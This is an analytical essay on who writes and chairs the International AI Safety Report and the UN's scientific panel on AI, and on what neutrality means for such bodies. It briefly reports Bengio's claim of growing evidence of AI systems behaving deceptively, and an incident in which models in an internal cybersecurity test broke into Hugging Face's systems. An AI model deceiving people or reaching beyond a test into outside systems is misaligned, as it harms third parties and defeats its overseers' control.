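# Who writes and chairs international AI safety assessments, and whether they are seen as neutral

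## The assessments, their contributors and the three camps that judge them

A scientific assessment is a report in which researchers review the published work on a question and set out for governments what that work supports, where experts disagree and what nobody knows yet. The best-known assessments come from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Artificial intelligence now has two international assessments. The International AI Safety Report grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain and has appeared in two full editions. The other comes from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), a group of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026. It released its first report that July.

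Both bodies present their work as independent science, and neither has a mandate to tell governments what to do. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and a winner of the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel. He has publicly warned that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. People who think that danger is remote, or that existing harms deserve attention first, have reason to care who chose the authors and who decided the wording.

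### How the International AI Safety Report came about

In November 2023, at the UK government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, some thirty countries agreed to support an "international, independent and inclusive" report on the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models of the day. *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023), a statement by the summit's chair, records the agreement and that the UK alone, as host, had commissioned Bengio to lead the work. The UK government described his job as chairing the writing group, with support from AI academics and advice from an Expert Advisory Panel of country representatives.

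In February 2024, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) set ground rules for the reports. They are to be up-to-date syntheses of the scientific literature, produced through an open and publicly known process except where government confidentiality or security classification prevents it. The UK government said the IPCC and similar bodies inspired these principles, and Bengio, in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, also names the IPCC as the model. The secretariat has no permanent home, though. The UK government (2025) undertook to provide it until the participating countries found "a suitable long-term international home", and as of the 2026 edition it was still partly in London.

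The series began with an interim edition, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024 in time for a follow-up summit in Seoul. It reported 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), came out on 29 January 2025, days before the AI Action Summit in Paris, and reported 96. The series has kept the shorter title.

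Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they added shorter Key Updates between editions of the International AI Safety Report because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. The first update, in October 2025, covered new capabilities. The second update, in November, covered risk management and technical safeguards, according to Bengio. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared on 3 February 2026, shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India. All three main editions have appeared shortly before a summit.

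All of them cover only general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The 2025 edition covers what these systems can do, what risks they pose, and what techniques exist to reduce those risks. It mentions benefits but does not assess them, as Bengio and the other contributors state. Readers who find the report lopsided because it dwells on danger are therefore objecting in part to the brief the contributors were given, which was to report on risk. The 2026 edition has a narrower scope, "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and omits several topics from the year before, including bias and privacy. Its risk chapters cover malicious use (criminal content, manipulation, cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons), malfunctions (unreliable systems and loss of human control) and effects on society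 (jobs and human autonomy).

None of the editions recommends policies. The writers can report that most risk management by AI companies remains voluntary, or that a given safeguard has known weaknesses, but they cannot conclude that governments should make the safeguard compulsory. Bengio and colleagues write that the panel of government nominees also "does not endorse any particular policy or regulatory approach".

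### Who drafts it and who only comments

The headline figure of 96 experts matches the total number of roles on the 2025 contributor list, but fewer than a third of those people drafted the text, even counting Bengio, the chair. Under him were 30 drafters: a scientific lead, a lead writer and a writing group of 28. The other 65 contributors were 32 senior advisers and 33 members of the Expert Advisory Panel.

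The 2026 edition has a writing team of 33: two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads, four core writers and a writing group of 24. Thirteen of the 33 had also written for the 2025 edition. A press release from the International AI Safety Report describes the work as "authored by" more than 100 independent experts. According to the edition itself, which is more accurate, a team of over 30 wrote it and over 100 experts guided its development.

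The other roles are advisory. Senior advisers are eminent researchers who review the draft. In 2026 there were 24, including Geoffrey Hinton (another Turing laureate), the economist Daron Acemoglu, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who has written at length against exaggerated claims about AI.

Governments take part through the Expert Advisory Panel, whose members advise the chair on content. According to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* page, they are also to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". Some nominees are officials and others are academics. In 2025, for example, the United States nominated someone from its Department of Commerce and Brazil nominated a professor from São Paulo. For the interim edition, the panel commented first on the scope and later on the full draft. In 2025 it had nominees from 30 countries,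 the EU, the OECD (an organisation of mostly wealthy economies) and the UN. The abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) gives 29 countries and the same three organisations. The United States is no longer on the list.

Outside specialists first read early versions of the parts within their expertise. The writers then assemble a single draft and send it to the Expert Advisory Panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. In 2026 the company and civil society reviewers came from 18 firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and about 30 organisations, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and RAND. The writers take up comments "where appropriate". Reviewers have no veto, since the writers and chair have full discretion over the content, and the chair is ultimately responsible for the text.

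The secretariat provides operational support. For the 2026 edition it had nine people at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and five at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

Contributors do not necessarily agree with every finding, so the presence of a famous sceptic or pessimist on the list is not proof of agreement. Bengio and the other 2025 contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major" about capabilities, risks and remedies. The disclaimer in each edition states that the text does not necessarily reflect the views of any one writer, adviser or supporting government.

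### The UN Panel

A temporary UN advisory body to the Secretary-General proposed a standing scientific panel on AI in 2024, and member states took up the idea that September in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/325 by consensus, creating the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum where governments and others are to discuss the Panel's findings.

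According to the UN's *FAQ*, anyone could apply between 25 September and 31 October 2025, and more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries did. The UN assessed applicants on their expertise in AI and related fields, then looked for a mix of disciplines, regions, sexes, and developing and developed countries, "with due consideration to nominations from Member States". No more than two members may have the same nationality. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. Guterres announced the appointments at the summit in New Delhi. AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) described the panel as an attempt to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate.

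Applications were open, but the Secretary-General's office chose the members from hundreds of qualified applicants, and it had to use discretion because forty people cannot satisfy every criterion at once. The 19 women and 21 men chosen first met on 3 March 2026 and elected two co-chairs, Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize and campaigns for press freedom and reliable information. Because the members were chosen before the co-chairs were elected, none of them owes their seat to the co-chairs.

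The Panel's mandate is wider than that of the International AI Safety Report. It covers the opportunities and impacts of AI as well as the risks, and excludes only military uses. The Panel must produce an annual summary report that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may add thematic briefs. Its preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, less than a week before the first Global Dialogue in Geneva, with findings in seven areas, including the science of AI, the economy, security, human rights, child safety and governance.

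The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) produced its *Preliminary Report* in about three months, with one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. That is very little time for 40 people who had not worked together as a body before, so the word "preliminary" is apt. In September the Panel published another report on AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) and the risk of losing control of them. According to the Panel's *Preliminary Report* page, the next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

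The 40 members are the authors, with no separate writing team or layer of senior advisers. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government. They describe the text as a "broad consensus" that no member has to endorse on every point. Three people from the United Nations University helped with editing and drafting, and nine rapporteurs from UN bodies such as the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education and culture, also assisted. To protect the members' independence, the drafting staff answer to the Panel on matters of substance, and the UN has no right to review or approve the findings.

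| | International AI Safety Report (2026 edition) | UN Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Founding decision | Bletchley summit, November 2023 | General Assembly Resolution 79/325, August 2025 |
| Leadership | One chair, whom the UK government commissioned | Two co-chairs, whom the members elected |
| Authors | Chair and a writing team of 33 | The 40 members, with some drafting help |
| Advice and review | 24 senior advisers, an Expert Advisory Panel from 29 countries and 3 organisations, outside reviewers | Outside experts, as the members see fit to consult them |
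| Role of governments | Nominate the Expert Advisory Panel | Appoint the members from the Secretary-General's list |
| Secretariat | UK AI Security Institute and Mila | UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, with other UN agencies |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI |

At least five of the UN Panel's 40 members had a formal role in some edition of the International AI Safety Report, based on a comparison of its contributor lists with the UN's *Panel Members* page. They are Bengio; Hoda Heidari, who was in the writing group in 2024 and 2025; Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel in the same years; and Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, both senior advisers. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee to the report's Expert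 Advisory Panel. The overlap is modest, but it makes agreement between the two assessments somewhat weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

### The three camps

In the interim edition, Bengio and the other contributors attributed experts' disagreement over the gravest risks to different expectations about what steps society will take to limit those risks, how well the steps will work, and how rapidly AI will improve. Some experts thought a slowdown was by far the most likely course, while others thought extremely rapid progress was possible or even likely. These differences, and a separate disagreement about which harms matter most, have produced three loose camps, and one person may belong to more than one.

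The first camp stresses catastrophic risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes harm on a very large scale, up to human extinction, because people misuse it or lose control of it. Bengio is the camp's most prominent member in either assessment. When the Panel's preliminary report came out, he said that there is growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI systems and that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems will not do catastrophic harm, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). His statement does not estimate the probability of such harm, and someone who thinks the danger is small could still accept it.

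It rests on an argument about how control could fail. In Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained*, Bengio names three conditions: a system has a goal its makers did not intend, it can pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. He argued that all three had been met outside the laboratory in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing an internal cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

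Risk sceptics think catastrophic risk from AI is remote, unproven or overemphasised, though they do not deny that AI does harm. They reach this view in two quite different ways.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, doubts that present methods will lead to dangerous machines. In May 2024, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta, he wrote on X that before anyone urgently works out how to control systems much smarter than humans, the field needs the beginning of a hint of a design for a system smarter than a house cat. On this view, catastrophe would require an ability to plan and act in the world that language models lack and will not gain by growing larger. Because his doubt is about the technology, a machine that planned well over long periods in unfamiliar settings would remove much of it.

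Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor do not need that premise. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI methods may keep improving quickly, and they expect the technology to matter as much as electricity or the internet. But they distinguish inventing a method from building useful products with it, and both from reorganising hospitals, banks and factories around those products. The later stages are slow, especially where mistakes can kill people, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect the transformation to take decades, which leaves institutions time to adapt. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does disastrous harm in pursuit of a goal nobody meant it to have, by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. Evidence that companies were rapidly handing consequential decisions to machines would weaken their argument much more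 than the release of a more capable model.

The Hugging Face break-in fits poorly with both positions. The agents carried out an intrusion of several steps, which is hard to reconcile with the house cat comparison. The victim was an organisation outside the test, so the harm did not depend on anyone adopting the technology. But the break-in refutes neither position, because the test had few guardrails by design and one break-in is far from a catastrophe.

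Fairness-focused ethics scholars study the harm AI is doing to people now, including discrimination, exploited labour, surveillance and the concentration of power in a few companies. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, is one of them. In March 2023 an open letter, which Bengio signed, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru and three co-authors of an earlier paper on the dangers of large language models replied that AI's harms are real and present, and result from the acts of the people and corporations deploying automated systems. They pointed to the exploitation of workers, the taking of data on a massive scale and the concentration of power, and objected to the letter's attention to imagined future minds.

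Their dispute with the first camp is therefore only in small part about how likely catastrophe is. Bengio and LeCun could in principle settle their disagreement by watching what the next systems do. Gebru's objection would stand even if the chance of catastrophe turned out to be considerable, because it concerns who is responsible for harm and whose injuries are considered. Scholars who share her view will look first at which topics an assessment covers, and the narrower scope of the 2026 assessment matters more to them than any single sentence about loss of control.

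People fit these camps imperfectly. Narayanan co-wrote both a standard textbook on fairness in machine learning and the essay on slow diffusion. He has been a senior adviser to all three main editions of the International AI Safety Report, and Kapoor was in the writing group for both full editions. Many other contributors have never taken a public position on catastrophic risk, and a person's field or employer is a poor guide to their views on it.

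## What neutrality can mean for a scientific panel

People in all three camps could agree that an AI assessment should be neutral but mean different things by it. One reader may want authors who don't take orders from any government or company, another may want each camp to have its share of the seats, and a third may only want the authors to say nothing about policy. A panel can meet any one of these standards without meeting the other two.

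### Five meanings of neutrality

Independence means that governments, companies, funders and the host institution cannot control a panel's authors by instructing or punishing them. Independent authors may still reason poorly, as when a retired professor who answers to nobody no longer reads work that contradicts her views.

Impartiality means weighing evidence by the same standard whichever conclusion it supports. People who are not independent can still be impartial. Forecasters at a state weather service, for example, depend on the government for their salaries, but they have no reason to prefer rain to sunshine, and anyone can check their forecasts the next day.

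A panel is balanced when its mix of authors reflects the relevant disciplines, regions or opinions, and it can be balanced in one of these ways without the others. The UN sought a mix of disciplines, regions and sexes for its Panel. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Panel's founding resolution, also requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country, and allows no more than two members of any one nationality or affiliation. None of these rules concerns members' views on the dangers of AI, so forty people could satisfy all of them and hold the same opinion. Even a balance of opinion does not guarantee impartiality, because a panel split evenly between committed opponents may contain nobody who weighs the other side's evidence fairly.

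Abstention from policy advice means reporting evidence without recommending a course of action. Both AI assessments have this rule. A panel can follow it and still cite only the most alarming or most reassuring studies. A medical committee can weigh every drug trial by the same standard and still tell doctors what to prescribe.

Perceived neutrality is whether readers believe that an assessment favours no side, whatever its actual merits. A panel can therefore be seen as neutral in one country but not in another. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* described the UN Panel's members as independent of any government, institution or company. But when the members were appointed, Lovelace, speaking for the United States, said that the country would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and objected to the "nontransparent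 way" the UN chose the members, according to the Inquirer. The Panel had published nothing by then, so the complaint cannot have been about bias in its findings.

### How audiences judge scientific advice

Governments can ignore an assessment they distrust, however good it is. Cash, Clark and colleagues suggest in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003) that efforts to turn science into action are more likely to work when they make information salient, credible and legitimate at the same time. The fullest definitions of these three terms are in their earlier working paper, *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (2002).

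Salience is relevance to a decision. For example, a farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall. Credibility is whether an audience finds the information scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Legitimacy is whether the audience sees the process as unbiased and fair, which depends partly on who took part, who did not, and whether anyone considered the audience's concerns.

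Cash and colleagues stress that all three qualities are matters of judgement, and that the US Congress and farmers in Zimbabwe will judge them differently. They also argue that each quality has a threshold, so strength in two cannot make up for failure in the third. The Global Biodiversity Assessment covered questions that held little interest for the parties to the biodiversity treaty, who largely ignored it. In the early years of the IPCC, participants from developing countries objected to the lack of scientists and perspectives from their part of the world, a complaint that better peer review would not have met.

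Improving one quality can damage another. If officials help to frame the work, the scientists are more likely to answer useful questions, but outsiders may suspect that politics has influenced the science. Excluding sceptics and unconventional experts may protect credibility but somewhat reduce legitimacy.

The evidence for this account comes from a literature review, workshops with practitioners, and case studies of water, farming, fisheries and El Niño forecasting. Cash and colleagues acknowledge finding no formula for balancing the three qualities. Their cases make it plausible that one perceived failing can make an assessment fail, but do not show how often this happens or how much the authors' names matter. Experiments on trust are better suited to measuring the effect of names.

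Most people cannot check the science themselves, so they judge an assessment by whether the process looks scientific, which recognised experts took part and which organisation ran it. Over time, a record of success can replace these signs. For example, a water manager on a Pacific island can compare an El Niño forecast with the rain that fell. Nobody can build a comparable record for the claim that a future AI system might escape human control, so readers will probably rely on the experts, the organisation and the process for longer than they do with weather forecasts.

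### Setting out options and arguing for one

The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr (2007) argues in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the closing chapter of his book *The Honest Broker*, that scientists can choose among four idealised roles. The pure scientist does research and stays out of policy. The science arbiter answers factual questions from decision-makers. The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to a single preferred outcome. The honest broker of policy alternatives tries to widen the choice or at least clarify it. In a later essay of the same title, Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which tells people what they could do and leaves the decision to them.

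An advocate might argue for a pause in training the most powerful AI models. An honest broker would present the pause alongside licensing, liability law and leaving companies alone, and describe the likely consequences of each. When the International AI Safety Report describes how well a safeguard works, it is closer to arbitration.

Pielke thinks open advocacy has a noble place in a democracy. He objects to stealth advocacy, in which scientists use their authority to promote a cause while presenting themselves as neutral. Adler (2007) gives an example in *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book. After the Danish statistician Bjørn Lomborg published a book questioning environmental pessimism, *Scientific American* ran a series of attacks on it under the heading "Science Defends Itself". Pielke remarked that the magazine was defending its own political perspective, and that a heading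 that said so would have carried far less authority. By this standard, a scientist who campaigns in his own name does less harm than one who campaigns through a supposedly neutral report.

Pielke also doubts that any individual can be an arbiter or an honest broker on a contested issue, since everyone has biases and nobody knows everything relevant, so he recommends committees. But a rule against policy advice doesn't guarantee that a committee will be neutral. According to *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* in Issues in Science and Technology, Pielke accused the IPCC, which has such a rule, of stealth advocacy for sneaking assumptions into its analysis.

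In practice, a panel can move from reporting findings to giving advice. The UN Panel found that most countries lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reported that the Panel urged governments to invest in technical expertise and strengthen international cooperation. Few governments would object to advice to train more experts, but the United States, judging by Lovelace's remarks, is suspicious of closer international cooperation.

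Authors do not fully control whether they stay out of policymaking. Adler notes that under the US Clean Air Act, once the Environmental Protection Agency finds that a pollutant endangers public health, regulation must follow. Officials who make that finding are therefore making policy, whether or not they want to. The same would happen to an AI panel if a law or treaty attached duties to its conclusions.

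### Four imagined panels

Suppose a government has to recruit 40 people, the size of the UN Panel, using only one rule. It could draw names at random from all AI researchers (a lottery panel), take equal numbers from each camp (a quota panel), or choose only people who have never stated a view on how dangerous AI is (a silent panel). It could also form a network panel, whose members are free of all outside control but were all found through the organisers' same circle of colleagues and former students.

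The table leaves out abstention from policy advice, because any of the four could adopt it after recruitment.

| | Independence | Impartiality | Balance | Perceived neutrality | Expertise it loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery panel | From whoever would have chosen the members, but not from their employers | No better or worse than the profession's | Roughly, of opinion among AI researchers | Fair among AI researchers, doubtful outside the field | Other disciplines, and most specialists |
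| Quota panel | Not assured | Doubtful in the members, possible in the text | Of opinion between camps | Best chance across camps | Specialists who belong to no camp |
| Silent panel | Not assured | Unknown | Not assured | Good at first | Most people who have studied the question longest |
| Network panel | Yes | Possible, but nobody checks it | No | Good inside the network, poor outside | Breadth |

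The great advantage of the lottery panel is that nobody can pack it. Members would keep their existing ties, though, and a researcher from a company laboratory would go back to work there afterwards. With only forty members, a view held by one researcher in twenty would get two seats on average, but none in about one draw in eight. Most members would be experts in something the panel does not need, such as making speech recognition run faster. There would be no economists or lawyers, and few members who knew much about biological weapons.

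The quota panel gives every camp a reason to trust it, since each would have members who could object to unfair wording. Opponents who check one another's claims may well produce an impartial text even if none of them is impartial alone. But members would hold their seats because of their opinions, which gives them a reason not to change their minds. Narayanan, the Princeton critic of exaggerated AI claims who has also written on fairness, might fit two camps, while a network security specialist with no public position would fit none and could not join. Neither the evidence nor the number of people in each camp implies equal shares. Whoever decides which camps exist would also have more influence than any member.

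A panel of people who have taken no public position looks neutral when it is appointed. But people keep quiet for many reasons, including employers' confidentiality rules and lack of interest, so silence is poor evidence of an open mind. Requiring it would exclude Bengio, LeCun, Narayanan and Gebru. This rule would exclude more expertise than any of the others, because researchers who spend years on a question usually publish an answer. It could also work only once, since the panel's first report would end its members' silence. Adler reports that Pielke accepts that politics will always affect who sits on advisory panels, but holds that members' policy commitments should not influence their assessment of the science. Setting this standard doesn't show that members meet it, but it excludes less expertise than requiring silence.

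Only the network panel is fully independent. Its members may be scrupulous, and they may know more about their subject than any other panel, but they have probably read the same papers, and a group seldom notices an assumption that all its members share. The IPCC once had a milder form of this problem. An anthropologist who worked on one of its reports writes in Anthropology News that earlier author teams had too many natural scientists from the Global North, and that the first report with a majority of authors from developing countries came more than 30 years after the IPCC was founded.

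### Choosing which risks to study

These recruitment rules don't answer the more basic objection that no assessment is free of values, because somebody has to choose what it covers. Authors could get every fact right about biological weapons and biased hiring software and still tell governments which to worry about by giving one forty pages and the other a paragraph. Cash and colleagues make a similar point about environmental science. Whoever connects research to policy decides which problems to consider, and audiences judge legitimacy partly by how those choices were made.

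The standard of proof is also a choice. Ressa said that the UN Panel required broad scientific consensus before it included a finding, according to The National. This rule protects the Panel from embarrassment, but it tends to leave out dangers that scientists do not yet understand well, and several of the gravest claims about AI concern such dangers. A panel that included any credible warning would more often alarm governments about things that never happen. Which mistake is worse depends on what is at stake and who would be harmed, and evidence alone cannot settle that question.

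A panel can still make its choices openly, by a method it states beforehand. Cash and colleagues describe how this worked in southwest Nebraska, where farmers depend on a shared underground water supply. Farmers and state managers chose the questions, such as what would happen to the water level if the authorities capped pumping, and scientists then built models to answer them. In the US National Assessment of Climate Change, regional groups similarly helped set the agenda before experts did the analysis.

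Stating the method for ranking risks does not make a panel neutral, because the choice of method affects the ranking. If a panel ranks risks by the worst they could do, human extinction comes first. If it ranks them by how many people have demonstrably suffered, discrimination and AI-generated abuse images come far ahead of extinction. The camps would still argue about the ranking, much as they now argue about the topics, but the rule would be public and anyone could check whether the panel had followed it. A panel could also rank the risks both ways and publish both lists.

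The General Assembly set the UN Panel's broad subject and let the Panel choose the topics of its thematic briefs. But Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found it unclear whether the Panel sets its own agenda, or how it decides what to write when its members disagree. They complain that the Panel's report smooths over disagreements that forty experts from many fields are bound to have. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested a norm of including all credible positions, which would show readers where the uncertainty lies, though someone would still have to decide which positions were credible.

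### Who approves the wording

The IPCC and the UN Panel take opposite approaches to how far governments should control the text. At the IPCC, governments decide whether to produce a report and approve its outline. Even single words in the outline can cause disputes. De Pryck (2022), in *Governmental Approval*, reports that some countries have opposed references to "fossil fuel". Scientists then draft the report on their own, and governments comment on a later draft.

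The approval session comes last and usually takes a week. Delegates go line by line through the Summary for Policymakers, the short version for officials, while the authors judge whether each proposed change is consistent with the chapters. When delegates cannot agree, a smaller group tries to find a compromise. If that fails, governments can have the disagreement noted or agree to delete the passage. Delegates from 195 nations attended the session for the 2023 summary, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

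Governments "accept" the full chapters as a whole, without line-by-line discussion, according to an IPCC (2024) fact sheet. Afterwards the authors may make only minor editorial changes and any changes needed for consistency with the approved summary. Governments can therefore influence the chapters through the summary, but only to a limited extent.

Governments spend a week negotiating an IPCC summary, and by approving it they endorse the science. Other countries then expect them not to dispute the approved statements in climate negotiations. De Pryck adds that most government comments make the summary clearer and that some provide a needed "reality check" on abstract wording. *How IPCC Science-Policy Interactions Shape Its Policymaker Summaries* (2016), which analysed every revision to one summary, found that most changes came before the approval session and mainly concerned clarity, rigour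 and explanation. Changes during the session had more to do with policy relevance, examples and nuances of expert judgement. One summary is a small sample, but in that case governments did not simply rewrite the scientists' work at the end.

But some of what governments remove is important. While approving a summary on cutting emissions, they fought over a graph that grouped countries' emissions by income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked, because both touched on ongoing negotiations. Frustrated authors suggested that the document had become a summary by policymakers rather than for them. On another occasion, a paragraph on climate justice stayed in only after authors threatened to resign. Approval also doesn't always bind governments. De Pryck recounts that the United States approved the summary of the IPCC's report on 1.5 °C of warming, stated for the record that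 this did not mean it endorsed all the findings, and later sided with Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia against "welcoming" the report at a UN climate conference.

The UN Panel has no government approval session like the IPCC's. According to the UN, the Panel's findings need no approval, and the founding resolution gives governments no vote on the text. The co-chairs hear the General Assembly's views up to twice a year. The lack of a government vote partly answers the question Tucker and colleagues raised of whether states could filter the Panel's findings as they do the IPCC's summaries.

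The arrangement was contested. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, Oweke writes that developing countries wanted more say over nominations and a modest channel for governments to give the Panel administrative guidance. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, so he was close to one side of the argument. He adds that governments also wanted to limit the UN to administrative and logistical help, because its agencies compete for mandates and money, and that there was wide agreement on protecting the Panel from big technology companies.

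Without an approval session, the Panel can publish findings that every government dislikes, and it can do so every year, whereas IPCC cycles take six or seven years. But no government has committed itself to anything the Panel writes, so any government can dismiss a finding without contradicting an earlier vote. Oweke sees a dilemma for any such body, because too much government involvement damages scientific credibility and too little can make the findings irrelevant to policymakers. The slower IPCC process also allows extensive review of drafts, which is much harder in an annual cycle.

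Morse and colleagues proposed a middle option, in which a council of 40 states could change the experts' text only by a two-thirds majority, and any member could add a footnote of dissent. No country could block the text alone. The experts would still have had to write with that vote in mind, as IPCC authors do when they anticipate objections and sometimes censor themselves.

Governments still have some control over the UN Panel because they appoint its members, and the General Assembly may reconsider its terms of reference in the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact. Within those limits, the Panel's leaders have unusual discretion. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the rules on conflicts of interest, drafting, decisions and approval. The resolution behind the UN Panel contains few such rules, and Oweke notes that the two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both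 write the procedures and apply them. Keeping governments away from the text has therefore made the choice of co-chairs more important.

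## A chair known for warning about catastrophic risk

Bengio campaigns in his own name for governments to act on some of the dangers that both bodies assess. This is awkward even if nobody doubts his honesty, because a conscientious chair who is convinced that a danger is serious may give it more space, or accept weaker evidence for it, without noticing.

### What he has said, and when

Bengio made his name with methods for training neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and became a public voice on catastrophic risk only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. In March 2023 he signed the letter calling for a six-month pause. In May he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. In July he told the Australian broadcaster ABC that he put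 the probability of a catastrophic outcome at around 20 per cent. These views were public when the UK government chose him as chair that November.

Bengio continued campaigning after his appointment. In May 2024, the month the interim edition came out, *Science* published a paper on extreme AI risks by him and 24 co-authors. According to SciTechDaily's *Leading AI Scientists Warn of Unleashing Risks Beyond Human Control*, their demands included licences for developing exceptionally capable systems and a readiness to halt development when worrying capabilities appear. They also wanted requirements that would tighten automatically as AI passed certain milestones and relax if progress was slow. That September, he and other leading scientists signed an open letter warning that losing control of AI, or malicious use of it, "could lead to catastrophic outcomes for all of humanity" (Fortune, 2024).

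In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a donor-funded non-profit in Montréal that is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to estimate what is true and answer honestly instead of pursuing its own goals. In October he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. In *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (Bengio, 2025), a December essay, he named three new kinds of catastrophic risk: destructive chaos caused by weak actors, concentration of power among strong ones, and loss of control to rogue AIs. The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report appeared less than two months later.

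In May 2026 he warned that AI could wipe out humanity within a decade, according to The Next Web's *The most-cited computer scientist alive says AI could make humanity extinct*. He also wanted independent third parties to examine how AI companies keep their systems safe.

In his latest public demand, on 13 October 2026, he joined Hinton and about 400 other scientists from 34 countries in calling for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would set standards for containing these systems and keep a registry of serious incidents, which should eventually be public. The signatories also wanted developers to keep the most advanced models disconnected from outside networks at first, and considered companies' voluntary commitments inadequate.

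LeCun did not sign. He has argued that the recent security incidents are mainly engineering failures and reveal little about existential danger. The signatories partly agreed. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them calling some breaches "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", which stronger sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments for testing) could have prevented. They and LeCun disagree about whether better engineering would be enough.

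### Speaking as chair and speaking as a researcher

Bengio tries to keep his roles separate by saying which one he is speaking in. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), an interview published the day the 2026 edition came out, he described the findings as chair. On treaties, he spoke as an AI researcher and said that countries had a "rational interest" in an international agreement, as they had with nuclear weapons. He also spoke as a researcher when asked whether anyone would solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) before AI transforms the world. He said he didn't know and was putting all his energy into it.

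Bengio does not keep the two fully separate. In the same interview, without changing roles, he said that AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". The first claim is a finding, but the second is a conclusion about who should act. He made a similar slip when he described the interim edition as a study of what AI could do "if governments and wider society fail to deepen their collaboration on AI safety". The governments had asked for a report on capabilities and risks, and his description adds the assumption that closer collaboration is the remedy.

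He explained why science and policy should be separate at the launch of the UN Panel's preliminary report in July 2026. According to the UN's automatic transcript, he said that truth is different from preferences and gets distorted when the two mix. His example was the political wrangling over the IPCC's executive summary, and he said that people who saw it first-hand had advised the Panel to keep science and policy apart. He also said that he and Ressa are both active in policy discussions outside the UN.

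Reporters asked for recommendations anyway. A Reuters correspondent inferred from the chair's remarks that poorer countries could not deal with the gap in AI power individually and would need "some kind of broader initiative". The chair replied, "I didn't say it, but yeah." Asked about urgency, he said he was agnostic about whether AI would soon speed up AI research dramatically, but that his role was "to raise a warning here that this could happen and we're not ready". His claim that "we're not ready" depends partly on how much preparation a person thinks is enough, so it is not quite a report of evidence.

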